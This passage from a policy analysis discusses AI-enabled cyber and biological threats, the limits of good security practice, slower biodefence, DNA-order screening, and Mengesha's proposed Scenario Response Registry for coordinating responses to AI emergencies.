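But the findings also show that most organisations are far from resilient. Security agencies have recommended these practices for years. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Suppose good practice stops 95% of attacks, 60% of organisations follow it, and every attack on the others succeeds. If attackers spread 1,000 attacks evenly, 430 succeed. If cheap AI lets them make 5,000 attacks, 2,150 succeed. Improving good practice until it stops every attack would still leave 2,000 successful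 attacks, because 40% of organisations don't follow it. Getting every organisation to follow it as it is would leave 250.

This evidence also gives some support to prevention. Some attackers relied on illegally resold access, which AI companies could make harder to get. Restrictions on the strongest models may also explain the absence of new kinds of attack, although criminals may just not have needed anything better. Even a short delay is useful while defenders are behind. The NCSC's David Chismon, who co-wrote the November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. An attacker's program can fail a hundred times with little consequence, but a defender's program that wrongly shuts down a hospital's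 network may hurt patients.

Old weaknesses may not remain the main problem. On December 1, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaw. It advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A company that takes a month to install an update would meet an older standard of good practice but not the NCSC's new advice.

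### Why defence is slower in biology

Even a month is quick compared with the time most defences against a new disease take. A software company can test a fix on copies of its program and send it to millions of machines in a day, while a vaccine maker has to test its product on people, manufacture the doses and get them to everyone who needs one. Engineers can also attack their own network to see whether a defence works, but nobody can release a dangerous virus to test a country's response.

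AI helps with only part of this. Researchers may get a vaccine candidate from a model in an afternoon, but AI can't shorten the months they need to see whether vaccinated people stay healthy. Attackers don't need to run safety trials. A seven-month buffer that was long enough to fix many serious software flaws could therefore pass before a vaccine had finished its trials.

Defenders therefore have to do most of the work before they know which pathogen they face. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing treatments that work against many viruses, such as a universal flu vaccine. Factories could also prepare to increase production quickly. All of these measures would help in a natural pandemic too, so a government could justify buying masks, for example, even if it thought AI would never help a terrorist. This makes the argument that resilience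 works against threats from any source especially strong here.

Keeping dangerous materials from attackers may be faster than building defences, since governments could require screening of synthetic DNA orders long before anyone finished a new vaccine. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They propose better screening of DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials. They also want trusted experts to use AI to try to get past these controls, so that suppliers can find the gaps. But screening has the same weakness as safeguards on AI models, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. The Singapore Consensus therefore calls for screening worldwide.

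Slow defences are a reason to start earlier, and one more reason to keep restrictions on the most dangerous biological help.

### Plans that assume prevention will work

Developers have said little about what should happen if those restrictions fail. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2026), Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies implicitly assume that prevention will succeed. The policies describe tests, thresholds and conditions for release in some detail, but contain much less about how a developer, a cloud provider, a power company and a government would act together after a serious failure. Mengesha calls this the *coordination gap*.

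Mengesha warned that in a crisis, people would be having the most important conversations for the first time. The dispute over Fable 5 three months later fits his description, since Anthropic and the government had not agreed beforehand what to do about a jailbreak.

He explains the gap by noting that a developer that spends money on emergency plans or agrees to slow down bears the burden itself, while everyone, including its competitors, shares the benefit. Companies also like to keep their intentions vague, because a published commitment reduces their freedom to bargain with regulators. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups could avoid a shared disaster if their members contributed enough money. When members didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes.

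Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry*, in which a public authority describes possible emergencies and each organisation files what it would do. In one scenario, attackers might be using an open-weight model against water companies. A cloud provider might promise to suspend suspicious customers within an hour of a warning, and a developer might promise to lend its best model to the engineers repairing the systems. The water companies might say when they would switch to manual control. If the cloud provider's plan depends on a warning that nobody has promised to send, the authority can discover this before an attack. Organisations could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

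Other fields already have shared rules for reporting and classifying emergencies. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators use a common scale for accidents, so they don't have to argue about definitions during an accident. AI emergencies are harder to classify, and Mengesha thinks a worldwide system is unlikely while countries distrust each other. He proposes starting with single countries, pairs of allies or particular industries, using procedures that could be combined later.

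Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file plans with the registry that they can't or don't intend to carry out, and that officials might mistake a filed plan for real preparation. Regular exercises would expose some of this, especially if they were unannounced. For example, an exercise could test whether staff at a water company that has promised to switch to manual control still know how to do it.
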